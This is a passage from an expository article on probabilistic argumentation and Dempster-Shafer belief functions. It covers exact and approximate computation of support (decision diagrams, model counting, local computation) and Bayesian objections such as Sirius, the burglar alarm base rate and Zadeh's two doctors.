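| ¬a1 ∧ a2 ∧ ¬l21 ∧ ¬l23 ∧ a3 ∧ l31 | 0.0079 |
| Total | 0.5126 |

Cetin and Bingol get 0.5047 because they leave out the last case, in which person 2 has the disease but infects nobody, while person 3 catches it from outside and infects person 1. They count person 3's outside infection only when person 2 has not caught the disease from outside, but the arguments that start with person 2 can also fail because the links fail.

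You can catch this kind of error by giving every assumption in one of the arguments a probability of 1. The hypothesis is then certain, so the result should be 1. If a3 and l31 are certain, Cetin and Bingol's formula gives only 0.9475.

Inclusion-exclusion needs 15 terms for the same network. Its running totals are 0.675, 0.480, 0.516 and 0.5126, so the answer is known to lie between 0.480 and 0.516 after the third total. According to Kohlas and Monney, Abraham's method may need more terms than inclusion-exclusion when there are few arguments, but it usually needs fewer when there are many. K. D. Heidtmann shortened the list of cases further by negating groups of assumptions together.

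### Why exact calculation is hard

None of these methods is fast in the worst case. Suppose every assumption has probability 0.5 and there are no contradictions. The degree of support is then the share of scenarios that prove the hypothesis, so calculating it means counting them. Such counting problems form the class #P, and the hardest of them, the #P-complete problems, are at least as hard as any problem in NP. Pekka Orponen proved in 1990 that combining evidence with Dempster's rule is #P-complete. Provan (1989), in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Dempster Shafer Theory*, considered exact calculation with the logical methods intractable even for moderately sized problems and recommended approximation.

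Finding the arguments can also be a problem, even when the rules are Horn clauses, which have at most one unnegated symbol. You can quickly check whether a given set of assumptions proves something from such rules, but there may be far too many minimal sets to list, so this stage can take longer than the linear time Cetin and Bingol describe.

Suppose a warning has to pass through 20 stages. Each stage has two messengers, either of whom can carry it, and each messenger is independently reliable with probability 0.9. A minimal argument that the warning arrives picks one messenger for each stage, so there are 2^20 such arguments, or more than a million. A good method can avoid listing them by handling each stage separately. At least one messenger is reliable at any given stage with probability 0.99, so the warning gets through with probability 0.99^20, or about 0.82. For some other problems,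 the worst case is unavoidable.

### Decision diagrams and model counting

A binary decision diagram branches on one assumption at a time and reuses a node when more than one path leads to it. The table shows one for the disease network. You start at the node in the last row, but calculate the probabilities from the top row down.

| Question | If true | If false | Probability of a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
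| a3 | Proved | Not proved | 0.3 |
| l23 | Proved | Ask a3 | 0.65 |
| l31, when a2 is true | Ask l23 | Not proved | 0.325 |
| l21 | Proved | Ask l31 | 0.6625 |
| l31, when a2 is false | Ask a3 | Not proved | 0.15 |
| a2 | Ask l21 | Ask l31 | 0.3038 |
| a1 | Proved | Ask a2 | 0.5126 |

For l23, the probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. The diagram uses seven questions instead of 64 scenarios, and for the 20 stages of messengers it uses 40 questions instead of more than a million arguments. But its size depends heavily on the order of the questions, and for some problems the diagram is huge in any order.

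Decision diagrams are an example of knowledge compilation, which means spending time once to convert a formula into a form that makes later questions easy to answer. Many current programs use a more flexible form called d-DNNF. Totis, Kimmig and De Raedt define its main properties in *smProbLog*. The alternatives joined by "or" must exclude one another, so you can add their probabilities. The parts joined by "and" must share no symbols, so you can multiply their probabilities if the assumptions are independent. After compiling a formula, a program can replace each "or" with addition and each "and" with multiplication, and put in the numbers. If you later change your mind about a messenger's reliability, you only have to repeat the arithmetic.

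This kind of calculation is called weighted model counting. Each assignment of true or false to the symbols has a weight, and you add up the weights of the assignments that make a formula true. But a knowledge base also contains symbols without probabilities, so you have to count scenarios rather than possible worlds. If Betty is unreliable, there is one world in which a limb fell and one in which none did, but both belong to the same scenario, whose probability of 0.1 should count only once.

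The definition of an argument in *Possible Semantics for a Common Framework of Probabilistic Logics*, by Haenni, Romeijn and colleagues, gives a way to compute the degree of quasi-support for a hypothesis h. You add up the probabilities of the scenarios in which the knowledge base and ¬h can both be true, then subtract the total from 1. Given Betty's report, "no limb fell" can be true only if she is unreliable, which has probability 0.1, so the degree of quasi-support for "a limb fell" is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The same calculation for a hypothesis that is always false gives the probability of the scenarios that contradict the knowledge base. This variant of model counting is called projected model counting, and programs for it already exist.

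Compilers can now handle many large formulas. *Numerical Considerations in Weighted Model Counting* (2025) reports that the compiler D4 took 3.82 hours to compile 100 formulas from a 2024 competition, an average of just over two minutes each. Calculations with exact fractions ran out of memory for two of the formulas.

Some recent research addresses needs that also arise in probabilistic argumentation. *Efficient Incremental #SAT via Cross-Instance Knowledge Reuse* (2026) is about reusing work between related counting problems, which would help when each new fact changes only a small part of the knowledge base. *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* (2026) is about spreading compilation across machines. *Variance Computation for Weighted Model Counting with Knowledge Compilation Approach* (2026) is about the variance of the result, which matters when the input probabilities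 are uncertain.

### Local computation

You can also divide the problem into small groups of related questions and pass summaries between them. Shenoy and Shafer (2013), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Bayesian and Belief-function Propagation*, showed that the same procedure works for probabilities and for belief functions. It needs two operations: combining evidence, written ⊗, and summarising it for a smaller set of questions, written ↓. If G is evidence about the questions in g, and H is evidence about those in h, the crucial condition is

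(G ⊗ H)↓g = G ⊗ (H↓g∩h)

The left side combines everything and then keeps only what concerns g. The right side reduces H to the questions that g and h share before combining, which is usually much less work. For probabilities, this is the distributive law, xy + xz = x(y + z).

In the messenger example, each group contains two neighbouring stages. The first group passes the second a belief of 0.99 that the warning got through the first stage, the second passes the third a belief of 0.9801 that it got through two stages, and so on. No calculation involves all 40 messengers. To get an answer for every group, you send summaries in both directions.

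The groups must form a tree, and any question that appears in two groups must also appear in every group between them. The three links in the disease network form a loop, which breaks this rule, so all three people have to go in one group. The size of the largest group mostly determines how much computation is needed, but finding an arrangement that keeps that group as small as possible may be very difficult.

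Belief functions are especially hard to compute for large groups of questions. Five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible combinations of answers. A probability distribution needs one number for each combination, but a belief function can give mass to any non-empty set of combinations, and there are more than four billion such sets. Real evidence usually has only a few focal sets, but their number can grow quickly as you combine evidence. Kohlas and Monney suggest using local computation for some parts of a problem and searching for arguments in others.

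### Settling for an approximation

Ignoring long arguments is a simple way to save work. In the disease network, leaving out the one argument that uses two links reduces the support from 0.513 to 0.494. This may not be enough for large networks. Cetin and Bingol found exact calculation impossible in realistic time and memory when they allowed two links per argument, because a paper in a citation network can have more than a thousand papers citing it, each with citations of its own.

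Alternatively, you can give each assumption a number that rises as its probability falls, and ignore arguments whose numbers add up to more than a set limit. If the number is −log10 of the probability, a limit of 1 keeps every argument with a probability of at least 0.1. In the disease network, this leaves out the same argument.

Ignoring arguments always makes the degree of quasi-support too low. But if you also miss some contradictions, you remove too little probability, and the degree of support may be too high. A guaranteed lower bound on support requires a lower bound on the quasi-support and an upper bound on the probability of the contradictions.

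It is even faster to work out each person's probability from those of their neighbours, as if the neighbours were independent. Person 2 has the disease with probability 0.3 and person 3 with probability 0.405, so person 1 gets it with probability

1 − 0.7 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.405 × 0.5) = 0.525

This is higher than the correct 0.513 because it treats person 2's infection as two separate risks, one direct and one through person 3. Cetin and Bingol identify this overestimation as one of the two main problems for fast methods. The other is cycles, in which a person's own infection could return to them through the network and count as new evidence.

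### ProbLog and answer set programs

ProbLog, a programming language introduced in 2007, uses facts with independent probabilities much as probabilistic argumentation systems use assumptions. A program's rules determine what follows from each combination of facts, and the probability of a query is the total probability of the combinations in which it is true. When the disease network is written in ProbLog, the probability that person 1 has the disease is 0.5126, the same as the degree of support.

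The answers differ for the negation. ProbLog treats whatever the program cannot derive as false, so the probability that person 1 does not have the disease is 0.4874. In a probabilistic argumentation system, the support for that is 0, because the rules only describe ways to catch the disease and don't rule out others. To get support above 0, you would have to add a rule that there are no other ways.

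Cerutti and Thimm (2019), in *A General Approach to Reasoning with Probabilities*, give every formula in a knowledge base an independent probability of being included. The degree of belief in a conclusion is the total probability of the subsets that entail it. If consistent subsets always entail either a conclusion or its negation, the degrees of belief in the two sum to 1. If some subsets entail neither, as in propositional logic, the sum can be less than 1. They prove this for consistent knowledge bases. For inconsistent ones, their formula corresponds to quasi-support because it does not remove contradictory subsets.

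Answer set programming can also leave a question open, since a program can have several acceptable solutions, called answer sets. Azzolini, Mazzotta and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Probabilistic Answer Set Programming*, give an example with two independent facts, a with probability 0.2 and b with probability 0.3. If a is true, so is q. If b is true, either q or an alternative, nq, is true.

| True facts | Probability | Is q true? |
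|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.56 | No |
| Only b | 0.24 | In one answer set but not the other |
| Only a | 0.14 | Yes |
| Both | 0.06 | Yes |

Under the credal semantics, the lower probability of q is 0.2, the total probability of the rows where q is true in every answer set. The upper probability is 0.44 because it also includes the row where q is true in only one answer set. These numbers are a belief and a plausibility, since each combination of facts allows a set of solutions, as in Dempster's multivalued mapping. The same rules in a probabilistic argumentation system would also give q a support of 0.2, but its possibility would be 1, because no argument would support ¬q when a and b are both false. Adding the rule ¬a ∧ ¬b → ¬q lowers the possibility to 0.44.

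Totis and colleagues' system gives a single number instead of an interval by assuming that the solutions are equally likely and dividing the probability equally among them. In this example, half of the 0.24 would go to q, making its probability 0.32.

*Integrating Belief Domains into Probabilistic Logic Programs* (Azzolini, Riguzzi and Swift, 2025) adds mass functions to ProbLog-style programs. In its example, 30 percent of the balls in an urn are red, 10 percent are blue, and the other 60 percent are either blue or yellow. A rule can depend on the belief that a ball is blue, which is 0.1. Statements about different urns are independent, but statements about the same draw are not. The method therefore combines statements about the same draw first, so that "blue" and "blue or yellow" become "blue".

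### When assumptions are not independent

If two assumptions depend on each other, you can often find a common cause and make it a separate assumption, as with the dog that might have misled both Betty and Sally. A common cause also limits how much support more witnesses can add. The probability that there was no dog was 0.6, so adding more witnesses whom a dog could have misled could not raise the support for a burglar above 0.6.

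Sometimes you know that two assumptions are related but cannot say why. You can then put a Bayesian network over the assumptions, as Haenni and colleagues allow. Suppose Betty is reliable with probability 0.9, and Sally is reliable with probability 0.95 if Betty is and 0.45 if she is not. Sally's overall probability is still 0.9. The minimal arguments are also the same as before, because they depend only on the rules. What changes is the probability of each case:

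P(Betty reliable) + P(Betty unreliable and Sally reliable) = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.945

For independent witnesses, the total was 0.99. When the assumptions are dependent, the disjoint cases and decision diagrams still work, but you have to compute the probability of each case from the network instead of multiplying the separate probabilities of the assumptions. This takes more computation.

If you know nothing about how the two women's reliability is related, you can consider every joint distribution that gives each of them a 0.9 probability of being reliable. The support for a fallen limb then ranges from 0.9, if they are always reliable or unreliable together, to 1, if they are never unreliable at the same time.

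## Whether ignorance needs something other than a prior

A Bayesian with no evidence about a question still assigns a prior probability to each answer. Shafer instead puts all the mass on the whole frame until evidence arrives. In *Visions of a Generalized Probability Theory*, Cuzzolin (2018) retells Shafer's best-known example of the difference, which concerns the star Sirius.

### Life near Sirius

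Some scientists have no evidence about whether there is life near Sirius. If they treat the two answers as equally likely, life gets a probability of 1/2. Then they realise that Sirius may not have any planets, which makes three possible answers: life, planets without life, and no planets. If they treat these as equally likely, the probability of life falls to 1/3, although nobody has learned anything about Sirius.

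The vacuous belief function does not have this problem. It gives "there is life" a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1 on either frame, and these values would stay the same if you divided "no life" into a hundred possibilities. *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (2012) formally defines vacuous belief in a way that this function satisfies and no single probability distribution can. Cuzzolin complained in 2020 that Bayesian reasoning "just cannot model ignorance".

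The choice of frame still matters once there is evidence. Suppose the scientists pick up a signal that is ten times as likely if there is life as if there is not. The even prior over two answers then gives life a probability of 0.91, and the even prior over three gives 0.83. Dividing "no life" into 99 possibilities would give 0.09.

The simplest Bayesian reply is that probability theory requires only that the scientists' answers to the two questions agree, not that their priors be equal. If they give life a probability of 1/2, the probabilities of the other two possibilities must add up to 1/2. So the example refutes only the rule of thumb that priors should be equal. This reply is correct, but the scientists still have no reason to prefer 1/2 to 1/3.

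Wise and Henrion defended a more careful rule called maximum entropy, which chooses the distribution that adds the least information to what you have stated. They cited a proof that its results do not change if you relabel the possibilities one for one. But splitting "no life" in two is not a one-for-one relabelling, and without other information, maximum entropy also gives life a probability of 1/2 on the first frame and 1/3 on the second.

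Another Bayesian reply is that ignorance shows in how easily a probability changes, as with Cheeseman's dice. In Smith's example, Max knows nothing about a coin and gives heads a probability of 1/2, and he still does after a laboratory reports that the coin is fair. Smith objects that Max's degree of belief has not responded to the evidence. But suppose Max began by treating every chance of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Seeing one head before the report would have raised his probability of another to 2/3, whereas seeing one after the report would leave it at 1/2.

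This answers Smith's objection, but the Sirius problem recurs when Max chooses a prior over the coin's chance of heads. If he treats all values of that chance as equally likely, the probability that the coin favours heads is 0.5, but if he instead treats all values of the chance of two heads in a row as equally likely, it is 0.75.

Spreading a prior more widely does not make it more neutral either. Suppose a physicist assigns a probability of 1/2 to some quantity being exactly 0, and spreads the other half evenly over a range of values centred on 0. Her measurement is three standard errors from 0. If the range is 20 standard errors wide and the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability that the quantity is not 0 rises from 1/2 to 0.92. If the range is 1,000 standard errors wide, that probability instead falls to 0.18, because the prior puts so little probability near the measured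 value.

Shafer (1982) found it paradoxical that the less you know, the wider your prior is and the more strongly it counts against the values that the data favour. A Bayesian would answer that such a wide prior is a confident prediction of large values and that nobody should use it to express ignorance, an answer Shafer could accept.

### When a small doubt removes all belief

Leaving mass uncommitted can cause trouble too. Wise and Henrion used an example from Shafer in which Fred says that the streets are not icy. Fred speaks carefully and honestly with probability 0.8, so the belief that they are not icy is 0.8.

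There is also a remote possibility that the streets are icy even though Fred was careful. He may have misheard the question, or it may have turned colder since. Once we allow for this, his being careful no longer guarantees that the streets are free of ice, so our belief that they are ice-free drops from 0.8 to 0, however remote the possibility is. A Bayesian's probability would hardly change. Wise and Henrion pointed out that a military system that used belief functions this way would ignore reports of incoming missiles, since every sensor can fail.

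You can avoid the collapse by describing the states of the evidence more finely. If something else goes wrong one time in a thousand, "Fred was careful and nothing else went wrong" has a probability of 0.8 × 0.999, and the belief is 0.799. Wise and Henrion anticipated that a Dempster-Shafer theorist would need such an estimate, and objected that Shafer's aim was to avoid them. But this estimate concerns how reliable a source is, which Shafer was always willing to judge. He declined to estimate something different, how often streets are icy. The example does show that belief functions need a judgement about which possibilities to neglect, and that a careless judgement can lead to serious error.

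### Evidence that nobody foresaw

A Bayesian also needs probabilities for the evidence. Shafer (1981), in *Two Theories of Probability*, used his Kansas house to argue that these are often unavailable. He had gone up to the attic to find out whether he could remove a wall, before he realised that the two rooms might differ in age, and he had crawled under the oak floor to deal with the plumbing. He had never considered how likely he was to find rafter stubs in the attic or a weak footing under the floor.

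This matters for the Dutch book argument for conditionalization, because nobody can sell a ticket on evidence that nobody has thought of. In the storm example, the bookmaker sold tickets the evening before, when both sides knew that a storm was possible.

Most of the Bayesians Shafer consulted replied that you can construct the prior afterwards. You imagine someone with your experience who had foreseen the evidence, and ask what probabilities that person would have assigned to it. Shafer thought this would work only for very simple evidence. The probability of what he saw under the floor falls with each detail he includes, such as the number of blocks, their sizes or the distances between them, and he could not say how much detail had influenced his judgement.

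He conceded that the problem largely goes away if you judge only relative likelihoods, as he did in his own Bayesian analysis of the house. He concluded that Bayes' theorem is one useful way to organise judgements and is no better justified than Dempster's rule.

That leaves the two theories equal, because the numbers in belief functions are judgements too. Shafer gave a score of 0.80 to the claim that the partition was once an outside wall. The remaining 0.20 measured how little he knew about building, and he saw no reason to count it as belief that someone had replaced the wall. It was not an estimate of how often builders replace such walls when they enlarge houses, which he would have guessed to be much lower than 20 percent.

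### The burglar alarm with a burglary rate

Kohlas and Monney's burglar alarm example shows how much can depend on a missing prior. When the alarm sounds, the support for a burglary is 0.99, because the probability that no other cause is present is 0.99 and *burglary* has no probability of its own. If you then learn that burglars come on one night in 1,000, you can add an assumption a3 with probability 0.001 and the rule a3 ↔ burglary.

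Out of 100,000 nights, burglars come on 100 and another possible cause is present on 1,000, with both on one night. Neither is present on the remaining 98,901 nights, so the alarm is silent on those under the third alarm rule. Since it has sounded, tonight must be one of the other 1,099. Burglars come on 100 of these, so the support for a burglary is 100/1,099, or about 0.091.

A Bayesian gets the same figure if the alarm is as likely to sound for a burglar as for another cause. If other causes set it off only half as often, the Bayesian answer is about 0.17.

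| Probability of a burglary on any night | Support for a burglary when the alarm sounds |
|---|---|
| None given | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 |

The 0.99 is a degree of proof, calculated without a burglary rate. It would be about right as the chance of a burglary only for a house burgled every other night. Of the 100,000 nights, 99,000 have no other cause for the alarm, but the alarm is silent on nearly all of these. Only 99 of the nights when it could have sounded have no other cause. The alarm is therefore evidence for an earthquake as well as a burglary, and the system cannot compare the two explanations until both have probabilities.

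A Bayesian can add that few people know the burglary rate for their street, but almost everyone knows that it is below one night in 100, which keeps the answer at or below about 0.50. Someone who reports 0.99 because they don't know the exact rate has left out this upper bound.

In court, though, there may be reasons to leave out a prior. Kerkvliet and Meester (2015), in *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions*, discuss a crime on an island where one of the inhabitants must be guilty. The usual Bayesian analysis gives every inhabitant the same prior. They argue that this does not describe what anyone knows, and that the population as a whole should get a belief of 1 and each individual a belief of 0. For this reason they keep Shafer's belief functions, although they reject Dempster's rule.

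Suppose one of 101 islanders is a criminal, and the criminal and the suspect share a trait that one person in 100 has. You expect one other islander to have the trait, so with an even prior the probability that the suspect is guilty is 1/(1 + 100 × 0.01) = 0.5. With a vacuous prior, the trait proves guilt only if nobody else has it, so the belief in guilt is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. *Assessing forensic evidence by computing belief functions* (2015) finds that the belief is always lower than the usual answer in cases like this, and that an even prior restores the usual answer.

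A vacuous prior made the number much higher for the burglar and lower for the islander, so leaving out a prior is not a reliable way to be cautious.

### A prior times a plausibility

Dempster's rule combines a prior with a belief function by multiplying the prior probability of each answer by its plausibility and rescaling. The results for the alarm and the island both follow from this. Every focal set of a prior contains a single answer x, and intersecting {x} with a focal set B of the evidence gives {x} if B contains x and the empty set otherwise. The mass on x before rescaling is therefore its prior multiplied by the total mass of the evidence's focal sets that contain x, and that total is the plausibility of x. For the alarm, the plausibilities are 1 for a burglary and 0.01 for no burglary, so the probability of a burglary is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01), which is again 0.091.

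For Betty's report, with a prior of 0.05, the same calculation gave 0.345, which is the Bayesian answer only if an unreliable Betty would always say that a limb fell (q = 1). That assumption makes her report the weakest possible evidence, so 0.345 is the lowest Bayesian answer for any value of q. If q is 0.5, you can get the Bayesian answer of 0.50 by lowering the plausibility that no limb fell from 0.1 to 1/19. Dempster's rule agrees with Bayes' theorem whenever the plausibilities are proportional to the likelihoods. Shafer's 1976 method for statistical data sets them this way, and Denœux describes the result as, in one technical sense, the least committed belief function that gives this agreement.

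Combining a belief function with a prior also discards much of the information in the belief function. The witness to the burglary gave Alice, Bob and Carol plausibilities of 1, 0.2 and 0.5. A different witness might give masses of 0.3 to {Alice}, 0.2 to {Alice, Bob} and 0.5 to {Alice, Carol}. The belief that Alice did it is 0.5 for the first witness and 0.3 for the second, but each suspect's plausibility is the same for both. The same prior will therefore lead to the same final probabilities with either witness.

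Cuzzolin gives Shafer's explanation that a prior behaves like an infinite amount of evidence for each answer it allows. Finite evidence always leaves some mass on the whole set of answers that are still possible. An even prior over three suspects leaves none, so it cannot represent a lack of evidence in Shafer's system. Bayesians do not accept this way of measuring evidence, and they do not object to a prior settling how to divide the uncommitted mass, because they use priors for that purpose.

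### The spy's coded message

Kathryn Laskey's *Belief in Belief Functions* (written in 1987) tests the two theories on one of Shafer's own model examples, a coded message. A spy tries to discover whether the enemy will attack at dawn. She may find that there will be an attack, find that there will not, or be unable to tell. She then reports in one of two codes, chosen at random. The first has a probability of 1/3 and the second 2/3. Laskey compared two versions of the story, which differ in a single code word:

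| What the spy found | First code, version 1 | First code, version 2 | Second code, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | APPLE | APPLE | APPLE |
| No attack | CHERRY | BANANA | BANANA |
| Undetermined | BANANA | BANANA | CHERRY |

The message is BANANA. In both versions, if she used the second code, the message means that she found there will be no attack. If she used the first code, the message is compatible with both an attack and no attack. In version 1 it then means that she could not tell, and in version 2 it means either that she could not tell or that there will be no attack. So in both versions the belief in "no attack" is 2/3, the belief in an attack is 0, and 1/3 is uncommitted.

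A Bayesian also considers what the spy was likely to find. Let the prior odds that she found "no attack" rather than "undetermined" be a to 1. In version 1, "no attack" produces BANANA only in the second code and "undetermined" only in the first, so the odds become (a × 2/3) to 1/3, or 2a to 1. In version 2, "no attack" produces BANANA in either code, so the odds become a to 1/3, or 3a to 1. If the two findings were equally likely beforehand (a = 1), the probability that she found "no attack" is 2/3 in version 1 and 3/4 in version 2.

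For a Bayesian, belief in "no attack" should be higher in version 2, whatever the value of a. Even without knowing how good the spy is, you know that BANANA fits "no attack" better when both codes would turn a finding of "no attack" into BANANA. Laskey also pointed out that a Bayesian gets the 2/3 in version 1 by setting a to 1, and she thought such hidden assumptions of equal priors were untenable when people combine several messages.

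A Dempster-Shafer theorist answers that the first code implies nothing about the attack in either version, so the belief in "no attack" is the probability of the second code, the only one that proves it. If it makes no sense to assign probabilities to the spy's findings, nobody has to accept what would follow from assigning them. Laskey left readers to choose, and said that anyone who accepts equal beliefs in the two versions should also accept Dempster's rule.

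The two sides are closer than this suggests, because belief functions can represent the difference between the versions if the frame lists what the spy found instead of whether the enemy will attack. The plausibility of "undetermined" is then 1/3 in both versions. The plausibility of "no attack" is 2/3 in version 1 but 1 in version 2, where both codes allow it. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio of these plausibilities gives 2a to 1 in version 1 and 3a to 1 in version 2, the same odds as Bayes' theorem. The smaller frame, which lists only whether the enemy will attack, loses this difference. That favours the Bayesian on one point, since the versions differ in a known fact about the codes and ignorance about the spy is no reason to discard it.

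### Belief functions or sets of probabilities

Many philosophers agree with Shafer that one prior cannot represent ignorance, but they replace it with a credal set, a set of probability distributions. If you know nothing about a coin, the set contains every possible distribution over heads and tails. Smith argues that belief functions are better at making degrees of belief respect the evidence.

One of his arguments is that having no evidence is a simple situation, so it is odd to represent it by an infinite collection of precise opinions. He also denies that evidence about a group is vague. A parent who hears only that the school caught someone smoking has definite evidence, but no grounds for accusing his own daughter.

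Smith's next argument is about evidence that supports only one side. A detective hears a woman's voice on a recording that has a 10 percent chance of coming from the scene of the crime. Her belief that a woman did it rises from 0 to 0.1, and her belief that a man did it stays at 0. If she had learned instead that a gang chose the culprit with a biased coin that had a 10 percent chance of choosing a woman, her beliefs would be 0.1 and 0.9. In a credal set, raising the lowest probability for a woman always reduces the highest probability for a man, so Smith says the opinion about a man cannot stay unchanged. But with belief functions, the plausibility that a man did it also falls, from 1 to 0.9. The argument works only if a person's opinion is belief alone, without plausibility, and someone who uses credal sets could likewise treat the lowest probability alone as the opinion.

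He then discusses two known problems for credal sets. The first, called belief inertia, is that evidence can be unable to reduce complete ignorance. Suppose a test tube contains chemical X or chemical Y, and you have no idea which. A test that is right 90 percent of the time indicates X. If your credal set included every prior from 0 to 1, it still includes every probability from 0 to 1 after the test. With belief functions, the belief in X rises from 0 to 0.9.

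The other problem is dilation, in which new information makes a precise opinion imprecise. You have no idea whether some proposition p is true. A friend who knows takes a fair coin, writes whichever of "p" and "not p" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side, and hides which side is heads. The coin lands showing "p", so it landed heads if p is true and tails if p is false. If you use a credal set, your probability of heads goes from exactly 0.5 to a range from 0 to 1. Smith finds this absurd because you have learned nothing about how the coin landed. Dempster's rule keeps the belief in heads at 0.5.

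But the rule also raises the beliefs in p and in "not p" from 0 to 0.5 each. Smith defends this by treating the coin as a witness who tells the truth half the time. However, the coin was just as likely to show "p" whether p was true or false, and the beliefs would have moved to the same values if it had shown "not p". Similarly, the chance of execution for Shafer's prisoner rose to one half whichever name the guard gave. Belief functions avoid dilation here by treating an uninformative toss as evidence about p.

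The test tube is a better example for Smith because the test is informative. Still, its 0.9 has the same limitation as the burglar alarm's 0.99. It matches the Bayesian answer if X and Y are equally common, but if only one tube in 100 contains X, the probability of X after the test is about 0.08.

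## Whether Dempster's rule combines evidence correctly

Belief functions can also give wrong results even when everyone agrees on the inputs, if the rule that combines them is faulty. In 1979 Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, gave an example in which two doctors each think a brain tumour very unlikely, yet combining their opinions with Dempster's rule gives complete certainty that the patient has one.

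### Zadeh's two doctors

The patient has meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. One doctor, whom we can call Adams, gives meningitis a mass of 0.99 and a tumour 0.01. The other, Brown, gives concussion 0.99 and a tumour 0.01. Dempster's rule multiplies their masses:

| | Brown: concussion (0.99) | Brown: tumour (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Adams: meningitis (0.99) | Contradiction, 0.9801 | Contradiction, 0.0099 |
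| Adams: tumour (0.01) | Contradiction, 0.0099 | Tumour, 0.0001 |

The conflict between the two doctors' opinions is 0.9999, so Dempster's rule divides the remaining 0.0001 by itself, which gives a belief of 1 in a tumour. The belief would still be 1 if both doctors had given a tumour one chance in a million.

Bayes' theorem gives this answer too. Suppose the doctors' numbers are likelihoods, so that Adams's report is 99 times as likely if the patient has meningitis as if he has a tumour, and impossible if he has concussion. With a prior of 1/3 for each diagnosis,

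P(tumour | both reports) = (1/3 × 0.01 × 0.01) / (1/3 × 0.99 × 0 + 1/3 × 0 × 0.99 + 1/3 × 0.01 × 0.01) = 1

Any other prior that allows for a tumour gives the same result. Xu, Yang and Wang (2025) prove in *Make evidence theory probabilistic again* that the two methods always agree in cases like this, where all the mass is on single answers and is proportional to the likelihoods, provided you enter the prior only once.

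In *Several Notes on Belief Combination*, Daniel accepts the conclusion about the tumour if both doctors are fully reliable. Adams has ruled out concussion and Brown has ruled out meningitis, so a tumour is the only diagnosis left. The conclusion seems absurd because nobody would keep trusting both doctors after hearing them disagree so strongly.

### Doctors who can be wrong

In his 2005 reply to Zadeh, Rolf Haenni blamed the model, which treats both doctors as infallible, rather than Dempster's rule. Haenni and Hartmann later developed a general Dempster-Shafer treatment of independent sources that are only partly reliable in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*.

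Suppose each doctor is reliable with probability 0.9. Discounting reduces Adams's masses to 0.891 for meningitis and 0.009 for a tumour, and puts 0.1 on the whole frame. Brown's masses change in the same way. The conflict is now 0.810, and the remaining 0.190 comes mostly from cases in which exactly one doctor is reliable. After rescaling, meningitis and concussion each have a mass of about 0.469, a tumour has 0.010, and 0.053 is uncommitted. The probability that both doctors are reliable falls from 0.81 to 0.0004.

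This does not depend on the exact figure of 0.9:

| Reliability of each doctor | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.010 | 0.053 |
| 0.99 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 0.999 | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.057 | under 0.001 |
| 0.9999 | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.340 | under 0.001 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A tumour is the leading diagnosis only if each doctor is wrong in at most about one in 10,000 cases. A Bayesian can make a similar repair by giving each doctor's report a likelihood of 0.001 instead of 0 under the diagnosis he left out, which lowers the probability of a tumour from 1 to 0.05.

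Haenni's reply explains Zadeh's result, but neither the reply nor Zadeh's story gives figures for the doctors' reliability. If those figures differ, they can greatly affect the result. With a reliability of 0.9 for Adams and 0.99 for Brown, the belief in concussion is 0.90 and the belief in meningitis is 0.08. Two doctors with good records could easily differ by that much without anyone being able to measure it.

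The problem may also have a cause other than unreliable sources. Daniel considers the possibility that both doctors are excellent but that they, or the engineer who wrote down their opinions, misunderstood what a mass is. Perhaps the doctor who favoured concussion should have put 0.10 on the whole frame, and the one who favoured meningitis should have put 0.14 there and 0.05 on "meningitis or tumour". With these corrections, Dempster's rule gives concussion 0.55, meningitis 0.35 and a tumour 0.01. Daniel advises finding out why the sources disagree before choosing a remedy, since the cause can't be inferred from the amount of conflict.

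### An opinion that makes no difference

Some critics think that the trouble goes deeper than high conflict. Tchamova and Dezert (2012), in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, describe a family of examples in which one source has no effect on the result, however much or little it disagrees with the other. The following numbers fit their pattern:

| Diagnosis | Adams | Brown, mild disagreement | Brown, strong disagreement |
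|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Meningitis or concussion | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Tumour | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any of the three | 0 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

In the mild case, the conflict is 0.1. Dempster's rule gives meningitis 0.6 × 0.9 / 0.9 = 0.6 and "meningitis or concussion" 0.4 × 0.9 / 0.9 = 0.4, which are Adams's masses. In the strong case, the conflict is 0.9, and the result is the same. Tchamova and Dezert call this the "dictatorial power" of one source. They find it unacceptable because both doctors are assumed to be equally reliable and Brown's opinion is not vacuous.

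Xu and colleagues answer that Adams has ruled out a tumour and the rule treats this as certain. This reduces Brown's opinion to "meningitis or concussion", which Adams already accepts, and Brown gives no reason to prefer either one.

You can test this answer by changing the numbers. If Brown moves his 0.5 in the mild case from "meningitis or concussion" to meningitis alone, the combined belief in meningitis rises from 0.6 to 0.82, so the rule responds to him when he has something to add. If each doctor is instead reliable with probability 0.9, the belief in a tumour is 0.01 in the mild case and 0.30 in the strong one, which shows that Brown had no effect before only because Adams was certain.

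Tchamova and Dezert anticipate this defence and reject it, on the grounds that Adams's exclusion of a tumour rests on partial knowledge and should not bind someone who knows other things. But if Adams could be wrong about the tumour, he should leave some mass on the whole frame. Bayes' theorem also makes exclusions permanent, since no evidence can raise a probability of 0. Their example is still a useful warning to engineers. A program that estimates masses from data may rule out a diagnosis simply because its data contain no cases of it. Dempster's rule then makes the exclusion permanent, and the low conflict gives no sign that anything is wrong.

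They go further and claim to prove that the theory contradicts itself, because it allows two sources to be certain of incompatible things but cannot then combine them. This does not follow, because conditional probability is also undefined when the condition has probability 0. In both cases the calculation fails because the assumptions cannot all be true.

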